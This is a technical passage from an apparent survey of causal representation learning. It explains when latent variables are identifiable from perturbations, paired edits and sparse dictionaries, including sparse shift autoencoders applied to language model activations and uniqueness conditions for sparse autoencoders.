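We need the list a to predict the effects of new perturbations, but not to recover the latent space, since the theorem also holds if each population has an arbitrary, unlabelled shift. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that we can predict the full distribution of observations under a new perturbation if its list, relative to the reference, is a linear combination of lists already seen. For example, if we have data from switching off genes 1 and 2 separately, we can predict what happens when both are switched off. The prediction is the same in every rotated version of the model.

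Knowing the latent space is not enough to predict the effect of an unseen perturbation. In one example from the literature, three perturbations have the shifts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the training data include only the first two. These two shifts span the two-dimensional latent space, so the representation is identifiable up to rotation. The third perturbation has the same effect as the first two combined, but nothing in the data links its label to that shift, so we cannot predict its effect. Outside knowledge can supply the link, for example a description of each perturbed gene, if the shift is a linear function of that description.

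To test the theory, they trained an autoencoder that encodes observations from one population, adds a shift in latent space, decodes the result and compares its distribution with that of another population. They simulated 16,384 observations for a baseline and for each of the three perturbations just described. For new shifts within the region that the training data covered, the autoencoder's predicted mean was off by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.131 for a linear regression fitted directly to the observations and 0.516 for the Compositional Perturbation Autoencoder, an earlier method. Beyond that region, the three errors rose to 0.090, 0.524 and 1.132. In theory the Gaussian covers the whole latent space, but with finite data the decoder has no training examples far from the centre.

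The new method's advantage over linear regression disappeared on real cells. One test used about 88,600 cells from the gene-activation experiment that Zhang and colleagues also analysed, including 131 pairs of genes. The new method predicted the effects of pairs left out of training better than earlier deep-learning methods did, but linear regression on the gene measurements did about as well. On a second data set of about 22,800 cells, the new method did as well as linear regression or slightly worse. Linear regression has no hidden representation, so accurate predictions for gene pairs are weak evidence that a model has found the cell's latent variables.

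### Predicting the effects of unseen actions

A continuous version of the problem, in which actions can take a range of values, does not need the Gaussian assumption. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study the model

Z = MA + V

X = g(Z)

Y = ℓ(Z) + U

Here A is an observed action, V is everything else that moves the latent variables, and Y is the outcome. A is independent of V and U, but V and U may depend on each other, so hidden causes can affect both the latent variables and the outcome. The task is to predict the average outcome under actions outside the range seen in training.

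A regression of Y on A cannot predict the average outcome of unseen actions. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two models can give the same average outcome for every action seen in training but different ones for other actions. The observations X supply the missing information. If a trained encoder φ is invertible on the observations and the average of φ(X) is a linear function of A, then under their assumptions φ(X) must equal the true latent variables up to an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a constant). The actions seen in training must fill some open region, so a few separate populations are not enough. The density of V must also be smooth enough to have a local power series, as Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians do.

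A second theorem shows that an affine map is good enough for the task. The method has three steps:

1. Regress φ(X) on A. The residual is an estimate of V, up to the same linear map.
2. Fit the outcome as a function of φ(X) plus a separate function of the residual. The second function accounts for hidden causes shared by the latent variables and the outcome.
3. For a new action, use the regression to compute where it would move φ(X), add back each residual in turn, and average the first function over the results, with a correction for its unknown constant.

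This works even if ℓ is nonlinear, because V can take any value. Even when the training actions are small, latent states far from the centre sometimes occur, so we can learn the outcome there. But such states are rare when data is limited. In a one-dimensional simulation, extrapolation was nearly perfect when the training actions ranged from −1.2 to 1.2, and worse when the range was narrower. In simulations with 2, 4 and 10 latent variables, training actions lay between −1 and 1 in each dimension and test actions between −3 and −1. The method had much lower errors than a neural network that predicted Y from A, and did about as well as a version given the true latent variables.

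### Right predictions, wrong variables

Return to the two populations with shifts (2, 1) and (1, 3), and suppose that the outcome is Y = Z₁Z₂. Someone who has learned W₁ and W₂ instead of the true variables will find a different formula from the same data:

Y = 0.48W₁² − 0.28W₁W₂ − 0.48W₂²

We now apply both perturbations together, which neither model has seen.

| | True variables (Z₁, Z₂) | Learned variables (W₁, W₂) |
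|---|---|---|
| Shift from the first perturbation | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Shift from the second perturbation | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Shift from both | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Predicted average of Y | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.48 × 26 − 0.48 × 1 = 12 |

(The average of W₁² is 26 because W₁ has mean 5 and variance 1.) Both models give the right answer, and they would agree on any other combination of the two perturbations and any other outcome. But neither W₁ nor W₂ is a true variable. The combined perturbation moves only one learned variable, W₁, although it moves both true variables by different amounts. And if we raised W₁ by one unit to change a single variable, we would raise Z₁ by 0.6 and Z₂ by 0.8.

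Saengkyongam and colleagues consider only interventions on A and argue that direct interventions on latent variables are ill-defined because the variables are hidden. On that view, W₁ and W₂ are enough for a planner who wants to choose the best action, but not for a biologist who wants to know whether a drug acts on one process or two, because the answer to that question depends on the choice of axes.

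### Using sparse shifts to find the axes

We can choose the axes by assuming that each population differs from the baseline in only a few latent variables. Suppose three populations have true shifts (4, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 4), which contain four non-zero numbers. In the W coordinates, the shifts become (2.4, −3.2), (1.6, 1.2) and (5, 0), which contain five. The true axes give the sparsest description, because any other rotation also gives at least five non-zero numbers unless it only swaps the axes or changes their signs.

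This works only if the sparsity assumption is roughly true. The original shifts, (2, 1) and (1, 3), have no zeros in the true coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the first lines up with the first shift, the shifts become (√5, 0) and (√5, √5), so choosing the sparser description would give the wrong axes.

Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, a change in circumstances usually alters only a few causal mechanisms. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) proved that this sparsity can make latent variables identifiable up to permutation and scaling. Their theorem covers systems that change over time and actions with unknown targets. The learned model must fit the data with no more arrows into the latent variables than the true model has, and the actions' true targets must overlap in a suitable way.

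In one example, there are three latent variables and three actions, which affect Z₁ and Z₂, Z₁ and Z₃, and Z₂ and Z₃. No action affects only one variable. But if the effects of the first action fill the plane of Z₁ and Z₂, an equally sparse rival model must also put them in a plane formed by two of its axes. The same holds for the second action and the plane of Z₁ and Z₃. The two planes meet only along the Z₁ axis, so this line must be an axis of the rival model too. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, a later paper (2024), gives the same intuition in a more general setting, explaining that a sparse graph from actions to latent variables forces the map between two models that fit the data to be sparse.

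The argument requires each action's effect to vary enough to fill its plane, for example because it depends on the system's previous state. A population with one fixed shift gives only a line. The fixed shifts (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have the same pattern of targets and six non-zero entries. After a suitable rotation they become approximately (1.41, 0, 0), (0.71, 1.22, 0) and (0.71, 0.41, 1.15), which also have six non-zero entries, so the two descriptions are equally sparse. More populations may distinguish them, particularly if some of their shifts affect only one variable.

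Even when sparsity fixes the axes, they may be those of the noise variables. Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the latent variables are independent of one another given the past and the action, which excludes immediate effects such as rain raising the river. Seeding the clouds changes rain and river level but not the dam water, so sparsity favours rain and dam water, the same pair that the absorption argument did not rule out.

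### Gene-perturbation models

Experiments that alter one gene or a pair of genes in each cell can produce hundreds of shifted cell populations. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues, 2022) introduces sVAE+, a model for such data. Each latent variable is meant to represent a biological process, and each perturbation shifts the means of a few latent variables.

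The method was tested on simulated cells with 15 latent variables, where each perturbation shifted one to three of them. The first score in the table measures how well linear combinations of the learned variables predict the true ones, and the second is the average correlation between each true variable and its matched learned variable.

| Method | Linear recovery (R²) | Match to individual variables |
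|---|---|---|
| Standard variational autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| iVAE: uses perturbation labels, no sparsity | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| sVAE: labels and a sparsity penalty | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| sVAE+: labels and a probabilistic model of sparsity | 0.86 | 0.88 |

All four methods recover nearly the same space, but only the sparse ones come close to the right axes. Even sVAE+ found only 47 per cent of the true links between perturbations and latent variables, and 54 per cent of the links it reported were correct. Its advantage depended on the shifts being sparse. In simulations with 10 latent variables, when perturbations affected a fifth of the variables, its match score was 0.83, compared with 0.53 for iVAE. When they affected half, the scores were 0.57 and 0.58.

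Nobody knows the true variables for real cells, so Lopez and colleagues measured how well each model adapted to held-out perturbations. The sparse models usually did best, but this is indirect evidence about whether the learned axes match the true variables. The shifts also may not be sparse. A perturbation may start by affecting one pathway, but experimenters often measure the cells hours or days later, when feedback has spread the effect to other pathways.

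Bereket and Karaletsos (2023), in *Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder*, combine sparse shifts with the assumption that the shifts of different perturbations add up. They also trained a version without sparsity, and on unseen combinations of genes the two versions often scored within one standard deviation of each other. We should expect this if a model can predict well without finding the right latent axes.

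Sparsity looked more useful for interpretation. In a data set with 722 perturbations, a classifier predicted the biological pathway of each perturbed gene from the list of latent variables that the perturbation affected. It was right 89 per cent of the time with the paper's model and 78 per cent with sVAE+. Genes in the same pathway therefore tend to have similar patterns of shifts, but this doesn't establish that each latent variable is one biological process, because genes can share a pattern even when the learned latent variables don't match the true ones.

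Neither gene model comes with a proof that its variables are the true ones. The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues assumes continuous measurements with additive noise, whereas these experiments count RNA molecules. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not cover their decoder, and that the theory's conditions on the targets and on the variability of the effects are hard or impossible to check in real data. Bereket and Karaletsos offer no identifiability theorem and rely on experiments.

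### Non-Gaussian noise

Sparse shifts are unnecessary if the mixing is linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, because ICA can then find the axes of the noise variables in each population separately. Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024) use this in *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* to find which latent variables shift between populations. They define a shift as a change in a variable's causal weights or in the size of its noise, not as an added constant.

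Chen and colleagues' method matches the noise variables across populations by the shapes of their distributions. Each variable's distribution must have a different shape from the others and, apart from scale, be the same in every population. The method then compares the formulas that compute each noise variable from the observations. If engineers pave the valley, the formula for the dam water, Z₂ − aZ₁, changes because a does, while the formula for rain stays the same. Chen and colleagues prove that this comparison finds every changed mechanism, even if many change at once and some arrows reverse direction. The full causal model remains unidentifiable, so we can learn that the mechanism with the dam's noise has changed, but not that it produces the river level.

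## Recovering single concepts from before-and-after pairs

A before-and-after pair shows the same thing with and without a change, whereas gene-perturbation experiments never show the same cell in both conditions. The pair might be two video frames from before and after someone pushes a ball, or two versions of the same sentence. *Causal Triplet* (2023) notes that researchers who work with pairs often assume that the noise variables behind the two observations are the same, except for the variables that the change targets.

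If the mixing is linear, with X = FZ, subtracting one observation from the other gives

X̃ − X = F(Z̃ − Z)

Subtracting one version from the other cancels everything they have in common, leaving the shift, though still mixed by F. Pairs also provide more information than a comparison of populations, because each pair gives its own shift, while each population gives only one average shift. Pairs that change the same two variables by different amounts can therefore span a plane, whereas a population with one fixed shift gives only a line.

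### Pushing balls around a picture

*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) proves what such pairs determine when the mixing is nonlinear. In its main example, an agent pushes several balls, the latent variables are the balls' coordinates, and the observations are pictures of the balls. The mixing function f must be invertible and very smooth. The latent variables can have any continuous distribution that covers the whole space, so they need not be Gaussian or independent.

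The agent applies the same set of unknown shifts δ₁, δ₂, … to every scene. The learner trains an encoder φ and guesses a shift δₖ′ for each true one, so that

φ(x̃ₖ) = φ(x) + δₖ′

for every scene x and every shifted version x̃ₖ. An encoder that outputs zero for every picture would satisfy this equation if all the guesses were zero too. To rule that out, the guesses must span all d latent dimensions.

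Let a(z) = φ(f(z)) map the true variables to the learned ones. Then a(z + δₖ) = a(z) + δₖ′ for every z, so a has the same slope at z and at z + δₖ. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that a is a linear map plus a constant if there are d independent shifts. They need a technical assumption to exclude curves such as a(z) = z + 0.1 sin(2πz), which increases by exactly 1 whenever z increases by 1 but is not a straight line.

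Sparse shifts narrow this down further. If the learned variables are Mz plus a constant, the equation above becomes Mδₖ = δₖ′. If every true shift and every guessed shift changes only one variable, each column of M has exactly one non-zero entry, so the variables are identifiable up to permutation and scaling. The learner doesn't need to know which variable the agent moved, or how far.

Suppose instead that the agent pushes one ball at a time but changes both of its coordinates. The perturbed sets {x₁, y₁} and {x₂, y₂} are disjoint. If the pushes on each ball go in at least two different directions, and the learner knows which pushes moved the same ball, the learned variables separate the two balls. But they can still mix each ball's x and y coordinates.

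Overlapping sets can separate the coordinates too. For example, the agent could also push both balls horizontally by various amounts, and then both vertically. We know from the earlier pushes that the learned version of x₁ can depend only on x₁ and y₁, and from the horizontal pushes that it can depend only on x₁ and x₂, so it must depend on x₁ alone. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in general, any remaining mixing is confined to the variables that two perturbed sets share. If the sets share only one variable, that variable is recovered individually. With four variables, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1} are enough to recover all of them, given two independent shifts for each set.

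Experiments on images of two to four balls measured the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average correlation between true and learned variables after the best one-to-one matching. MCC was at least 0.97 when each push moved one coordinate. When each push moved two, MCC was 0.71 to 0.87 with as many different pushes as coordinates, and 0.86 to 0.93 with pushes on every possible pair of coordinates. In simulations with 20 Gaussian variables and one-variable shifts, MCC was 0.99 when every sample received every shift, as the theory assumes, but 0.88 when each sample received only one.

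### The Sparse Shift Autoencoder

Ahuja and colleagues assume that f is invertible, which is unrealistic for a language model if its activations represent more concepts than they have dimensions. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using only the differences between paired activations. In one example, two short descriptions of a frame differ in attractiveness, colour and texture, but agree on its shape and on what the object is, so we need to explain only the three concepts that changed.

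Leaving out the constant, the linear representation hypothesis is h = Fc, where c lists the concept values in a text and the columns of F are their directions. Let V be the set of concepts that differ in at least one pair in the data, and F_V the matrix of their directions. For any pair,

Δh = F_V Δc

where Δc lists the changes in the concepts in V. The other concepts cancel, even if there are millions of them.

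A Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE) learns from these differences in four steps:

1. Run both texts through the language model, take the final-layer activation of the last token in each, and subtract one from the other to get Δh.
2. Encode the difference as Δĉ = R(Δh − b) + b′, where R is a learned matrix and b and b′ are learned constant vectors.
3. Decode it as Δĥ = DΔĉ + b, where the columns of D are the learned directions.
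4. Adjust R, D, b and b′ to minimise the average of ‖Δh − Δĥ‖², while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in Δĉ at or below a limit β.

Unlike an ordinary SAE's encoder, this one has no TopK step and keeps negative weights, since an edit can reduce a concept as well as increase it. In theory, Δĉ has one entry for each concept in V, and β equals the true average number of concepts that change, but nobody knows either number for real text. Joshi and colleagues choose β and the learning rate by looking for settings at which training runs from several random starting points agree. They limit the average absolute size of the entries rather than their count, because gradient descent can't optimize a count directly. They also give the columns of D unit length so that the network can't meet the limit just by shrinking its code.

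Their theory makes four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Linear representation | Activations are linear in the concepts: h = Fc |
| 2. Injectivity | Two different changes to the concepts in V never produce the same Δh |
| 3. Span | The concept shifts in the data span all the dimensions of V |
| 4. Variability | (a) For each concept in V, the pairs that leave it unchanged between them change every other concept in V. (b) Among pairs that change the same set of concepts, the shifts have a continuous density over all the dimensions of that set |

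Proposition 1 needs only the first three assumptions, not sparsity. Assumption 2 makes exact reconstruction possible, so any best-fitting SSAE reconstructs every difference exactly. If we leave out the constants, DRF_VΔc = F_VΔc for every shift in the data. Since the shifts span all dimensions, DRF_V = F_V. The square matrix L = RF_V must then be invertible, because otherwise D could not restore the information L had lost. The code is therefore LΔc and the dictionary is D = F_V L⁻¹, so the concept shifts are identifiable up to a linear map.

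That is not enough for steering (adding a direction to an activation to change the model's output), because each column of D can change every concept in V. Joshi and colleagues point out that working out L would take further pairs that each change one known concept. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), which proposes another way to extract concepts from language models, also proves identifiability only up to linear mixtures and describes recovering individual concepts as a substantial challenge.

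### Why any other basis is less sparse

The concept shifts are identifiable up to permutation and scaling if we add Assumption 4 and the sparsity limit (Proposition 2). The proof reuses an argument from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022), where sparsity meant that each prediction task depended on only a few features.

Each entry of the learned code is a weighted sum of concept shifts:

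Δĉⱼ = Lⱼ₁Δc₁ + Lⱼ₂Δc₂ + …

Under Assumption 4(b), the contributions of the changed concepts to this sum cancel exactly with probability zero. The entry is therefore non-zero whenever the pair changes at least one concept that the entry depends on, meaning one with a non-zero weight in the sum.

Since L is invertible, we can reorder the entries so that entry 1 depends on concept 1, entry 2 on concept 2, and so on. For every pair, the code then has at least as many non-zero entries as there are changed concepts. It has more if entry 1 also depends on concept 2 and the pair changes concept 2 but not concept 1. Assumption 4(a) guarantees that such pairs exist for any two concepts. Any mixing therefore raises the average count above β, so if a code stays within the limit, each of its entries depends on a single concept.

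For example, suppose there are two concepts and three equally common kinds of pair. An alternative code has Δc₁ as its first entry and Δc₂ − Δc₁ as its second.

| What the pair changes | True shift | Rival code |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | (s, 0) | (s, −s) |
| Concept 2 | (0, t) | (0, t) |
| Both | (s, t) | (s, t − s) |

The true shifts have 4/3 non-zero entries on average, and the rival code has 5/3. But if every change has size 1, the last rival code becomes (1, 0), and the averages are equal. Assumption 4(b) excludes this case. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* gives other distributions that fail the condition, including any that puts positive probability on a single point and any Gaussian confined to a lower-dimensional subspace.

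### Tests on language models

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on activations of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They made four data sets of roughly 100 to 200 word pairs each. In the first, only the language is meant to change, from English to French, and in the second, only the gender, from masculine to feminine. The third has equal numbers of pairs that change gender, language or both. The fourth mixes English–French pairs with English–German ones. They also used four existing data sets: TruthfulQA, which covers truthful and untruthful answers; prompts about sycophancy; prompts about refusal; and Bias in Bios, which contains short biographies labelled by gender and profession.

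For comparison, they used a public SAE for each model and trained three kinds of ordinary SAE themselves. They also trained linear probes, which are given the concept labels. The table shows the MCC between learned variables and labels. For ordinary SAEs, it shows the best one in each case.

| Pairs | Gemma: SSAE | Gemma: best SAE | Gemma: probe | Pythia: SSAE | Pythia: best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
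| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Masculine to feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| English to French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

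The SSAE did better than the best ordinary SAE in 15 of the 16 comparisons, but often by only one or two hundredths. The one large gap, 0.90 against 0.58, nearly disappears on Pythia, where the public SAE scored 0.70.

Several of these data sets can't test Proposition 2. The English–French pairs, the masculine–feminine pairs and TruthfulQA each vary a single concept, so there is nothing to separate. The third data set varies two concepts, but it contains the same three kinds of pair as the example above, and its concepts are nearly binary. If making a word feminine always moved the activation by the same amount, Assumption 4(b) would fail and the rival code would be just as sparse. The method Joshi and colleagues use in practice might still recover the true code, because it limits the size of the entries. With two perpendicular concept directions of unit length, the absolute entries for the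 three kinds of pair add up to 4 in the true code and about 4.83 in the rival one. That advantage depends on the angle between the directions, which does not appear in the theorem, and it disappears if the angle is 120 degrees or more.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the code. In a separate test on five of the data sets, the MCC was between 0.93 and 0.99 when the code had exactly one entry per varying concept, and between 0.69 and 0.76 when the code was longer. The proof does not cover longer codes, because L is then not square. An extra entry can also make a code sparser without making it more accurate. If all changes have size 1, a third entry for "feminine and French" reduces the average number of nonzero entries in the third data set from 4/3 to 1. For real text, where nobody knows how many concepts vary, Joshi and colleagues make the code as long as the activation vector.

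Steering accuracy nevertheless improved with longer codes. This accuracy is how close each learned direction is to the actual change in activation for held-out pairs that differ in one concept. SSAE directions were generally closer than those of the other methods, especially for the data sets with two concepts. An SSAE direction for English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, where ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. So a direction can be useful for steering even when the MCC is fairly low.

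In another test, they picked the SSAE direction that correlated best with gender in the biographies and added it to Gemma's activations while the model continued a sentence. Female pronouns appeared at a lower steering strength than with the public SAE. The published samples suggest that other things changed too. One prompt begins with the CEO of a technology start-up announcing something. Without steering, the three continuations were about a shutdown, job cuts and a new vision for healthcare. At the three lowest steering strengths, the CEO resigned, retired or left in seven of the nine continuations. Nine samples are too few to tell whether the direction contains more than gender or only made "her" more likely as the next word, with "resignation" appearing because it is common after "announced her".

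### How many concepts can vary

Under Assumption 2, V can't contain more concepts than the activation has dimensions, typically around a thousand, because a matrix with more columns than rows can't be injective. With more concepts than that, some different changes to the concepts would have the same effect on the activation. With the earlier directions east, north and north-east, for example, raising the first two concepts by one unit each has the same effect as raising the third by √2.

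This makes it harder to get suitable pairs without much effort. Joshi and colleagues propose pairing any two texts drawn at random from a data set. But two random texts can differ in almost anything, so with enough pairs, V will include nearly every concept that varies in the data. If there are more such concepts than dimensions, the theorem no longer applies, and we need uniqueness conditions like those for ordinary SAEs. Making pairs by careful editing keeps V small, but someone has to decide what to edit.

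Assumption 1 can be partly checked, because if a model represents a concept linearly, pairs that differ only in that concept should have roughly parallel difference vectors, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains. Linearity may also depend on the layer. Joshi and colleagues use the final layer because the theoretical case for linearity is strongest there. Among the layers they tried in Llama-3.1-8B, steering was most accurate at the last one and almost as accurate around layers 13 to 15.

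### Concepts that always change together

Assumption 4(a) can hold even if every pair changes all but one of the concepts in V and the concepts are correlated. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* argues that it usually holds when the data contain a very large number of different sets of changed concepts.

But no amount of data helps if two concepts always change together. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of sentiment and topic in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If every pair that changes one also changes the other, an SSAE won't recover either separately. We also couldn't test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without a case where one changes and the other stays the same.

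By the proof, the entry for concept 1 can include concept 2 without becoming less sparse if and only if concept 1 changes whenever concept 2 does. If the two always change together, both entries can be mixtures. If they also change in a fixed proportion, their shifts span only one dimension, so the data contain only one variable to find.

Other concepts may still be recoverable. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* conjectures that without this condition, some groups of variables would remain mixed while the rest separate. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* proves results of this kind for systems with actions or changes over time, and uses the causal graph to determine which variables can remain mixed with each other.

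### Edits that bring their consequences along

Two concepts may also change together because one causes the other. Consider restaurant reviews. Let c₁ be how good the food was and c₂ how keen the reviewer is to return:

c₁ = ε₁

c₂ = 2c₁ + ε₂

An editor who changes the soup from delicious to cold will usually also rewrite the review's ending, because a reviewer who hated the soup is unlikely to promise to come back. This edit shifts the concepts by (s, 2s). Another editor leaves the food alone but adds that the reviewer is moving to another city, which shifts the concepts by (0, t).

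Both parts of Assumption 4 fail for these concepts. No pair changes c₁ without changing c₂, and the shifts (s, 2s) lie on a line instead of filling the plane. Both parts hold for the noise variables, however, if s and t vary continuously. The first edit shifts the noise variables by (s, 0) and the second by (0, t), so each changes without the other. The noise variables also give the sparser description, with one non-zero entry per pair, compared with an average of 1.5 for the concepts if the two kinds of edit are equally common.

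If f₁ and f₂ are the directions for the two concepts, the activation moves by s(f₁ + 2f₂) after the first edit and by tf₂ after the second. Provided f₁ and f₂ are not parallel, the noise variables satisfy all four assumptions. Proposition 2 then guarantees that the SSAE learns the directions f₁ + 2f₂ and f₂, up to order and scale. These are the total-effect directions. With more concepts and a matrix A of direct effects, the same reasoning gives

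Δh = F_V(I − A)⁻¹Δε

so if each edit shifts few noise variables and they satisfy Assumption 4, the SSAE learns the columns of F_V(I − A)⁻¹. The decoder has absorbed the causal arrows, as a free mixing function can under any pure shift.

*When Language Representations Interact* calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. In that case, A is zero and the two sets of directions are the same. Otherwise, labeling the first learned direction "food quality" is partly wrong, because adding it to an activation imitates a consistent rewrite of the review, which changes the ending as well as the food.

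The outcome also depends on how people edit. Suppose some careless editors change the soup but leave the cheerful ending, which shifts the concepts by (s, 0). There are now three kinds of shift, along f₁ + 2f₂, f₂ and f₁, but a code with two entries can give only two of them their own direction. The sparsest code does this for the two most common kinds. If half the edits are consistent rewrites, 30 per cent change only the ending and 20 per cent are careless, the code for the noise variables has 1.2 non-zero entries on average and the code for the concepts has 1.5. The sparsest code uses the true concept directions only if consistent rewrites are the rarest kind. The same language model, with the same activations, can therefore appear to have different concepts if its users edit their texts differently.

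If the food affects the ending by an amount that varies from pair to pair, the noise variables lose their advantage, but the concepts still do not satisfy Assumption 4(a). The SSAE can then recover f₂, but for the food, f₁ plus any multiple of f₂ gives a code as sparse as f₁ alone does.

Ahuja and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the scene just before a push with the scene at the moment of the push, before any consequences follow. If the agent moves a ball to the edge of a table, the second picture shows the ball there before it falls. A finished text has no moment before the consequences, unless the editor deliberately makes the review inconsistent.

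Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, do include the consequences, and still recover the causal variables and the graph. They assume that the mixing function and the causal mechanisms are invertible, and that the pairs come from perfect interventions with unknown targets, with each variable targeted in some pairs. The variables are then identifiable up to their order and a separate invertible function for each. They also prove that if we describe each state by the noise values that would have produced it without an intervention, only the target's entry changes. So the noise variables give the sparsest description in their setting too.

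Interventions reveal the causal variables because the target's new value does not depend on the target's causes. Suppose an editor writes a new ending without looking at the rest of the review, so that c₂ takes a value v whatever the food was like. If we had both full versions of the review, we could find that v is unrelated to c₁. But an SSAE receives only the difference, (0, v − c₂), which has the same form as an ordinary shift in c₂. So even if every edit were a perfect intervention on one concept, the SSAE would still learn f₁ + 2f₂ and f₂.

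## When a sparse dictionary is the only one that fits the data

Researchers train an ordinary SAE on a language model's activations, without interventions or before-and-after pairs. If only one dictionary fits those activations, it must be because the codes are sparse. Mathematicians working on dictionary learning studied when sparsity is enough to make the dictionary unique before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, and the recent theorems about SAEs build on their work.

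### When a known dictionary gives only one code

Suppose first that we already know the dictionary. To the directions east, north and north-east from the earlier example we add south-east, and we leave the diagonal directions unscaled to keep the numbers simple:

e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), e₁ + e₂ = (1, 1), e₁ − e₂ = (1, −1)

Any two of them span the plane, so each of the six pairs gives a code for the activation (2, 1).

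| Active directions | Weights that give (2, 1) |
|---|---|
| e₁ and e₂ | 2 and 1 |
| e₁ and e₁ + e₂ | 1 and 1 |
| e₂ and e₁ − e₂ | 3 and 2 |
| e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂ | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| e₁ and e₁ − e₂ | 3 and −1 |
| e₂ and e₁ + e₂ | −1 and 2 |

All six codes are exact and have two active directions. An SAE that forbids negative weights still has four to choose from.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, one in which some direction is a weighted sum of the others. Here the spark is 3, because any two of the directions are independent but any three are not. If two codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero weights, give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero weights. When the spark is greater than 2k, this is possible only if z = z′. When the spark is 2k or less, some weighted sum of at most 2k directions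 is zero, and we can split its terms across the equation, with at most k on each side, to get two codes for one activation. So every k-sparse code is unique exactly when the spark exceeds 2k. For our four directions, this holds for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

The test is easier to pass in more dimensions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition if the activations have at least 2k dimensions. A random dictionary for activations with 768 dimensions would therefore pass easily at k = 40, which requires only 80. But an SAE learns its directions in training, so this result doesn't guarantee that its dictionary passes. Computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) points out, so no known method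 can do it efficiently for a large dictionary.

The spark also says nothing about near-misses. Two unit directions one degree apart are independent, but replacing one with the other changes the activation by less than 0.02. An SAE with a small reconstruction error could easily confuse them. The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules this out. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

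for every sufficiently sparse z, with δ less than 1. In other words, any small group of directions must be nearly perpendicular. If the property holds for all z with at most 2k non-zero weights, two k-sparse codes whose reconstructions differ by η can differ by at most η/√(1 − δ).

This is also hard to check because it covers every group of 2k directions. A simpler test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. RIP holds for groups of 2k if (2k − 1)μ is less than 1. At k = 40, μ would have to be below 0.013. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.033, so every SAE of that size fails this test, though it may still satisfy RIP.

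*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because their features are correlated. It describes a proposal to fine-tune the language model together with its SAE while forcing the directions to be orthogonal. This helps make the codes unique, but the codes then describe the fine-tuned model, not the original.

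### How many samples determine the dictionary

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that enough sparse data can determine both. Suppose the true dictionary has m directions and satisfies the spark condition. Then there are sets of

N = k × (m choose k)²

k-sparse codes for which the resulting data have only one sparse description. Any other dictionary of m directions that reconstructs all the data exactly with k-sparse codes must be the true one, apart from order and scale (including sign). The rival dictionary does not have to satisfy the spark condition.

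The proof uses a counting argument. Call the features with non-zero weights on an input its active set. There are (m choose k) possible active sets of size k. For each one, the data include k × (m choose k) activations, with weights varied enough that any k of these activations are linearly independent. An alternative dictionary also has only (m choose k) active sets, so it must use the same one for at least k of these activations. Those k activations span a k-dimensional space, so the active sets that produce them in the two dictionaries must have the same span. If two true active sets share only one feature, their spans meet only along that feature's direction. The corresponding spans in the alternative dictionary meet along the same line, so that dictionary must contain the direction too.

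For m = 10 and k = 2, there are 45 possible active sets, so the formula gives 2 × 45² = 4,050 samples. Later bounds are smaller, but they are also enormous for an SAE with 4,096 features, 40 of which are active at a time.

| Samples that guarantee uniqueness | m = 10, k = 2 | m = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, chosen codes: k(m choose k)² | 4,050 | about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Hillar and Sommer, k + 1 random codes for every active set: (k + 1)(m choose k) | 135 | about 10⁹⁸ |
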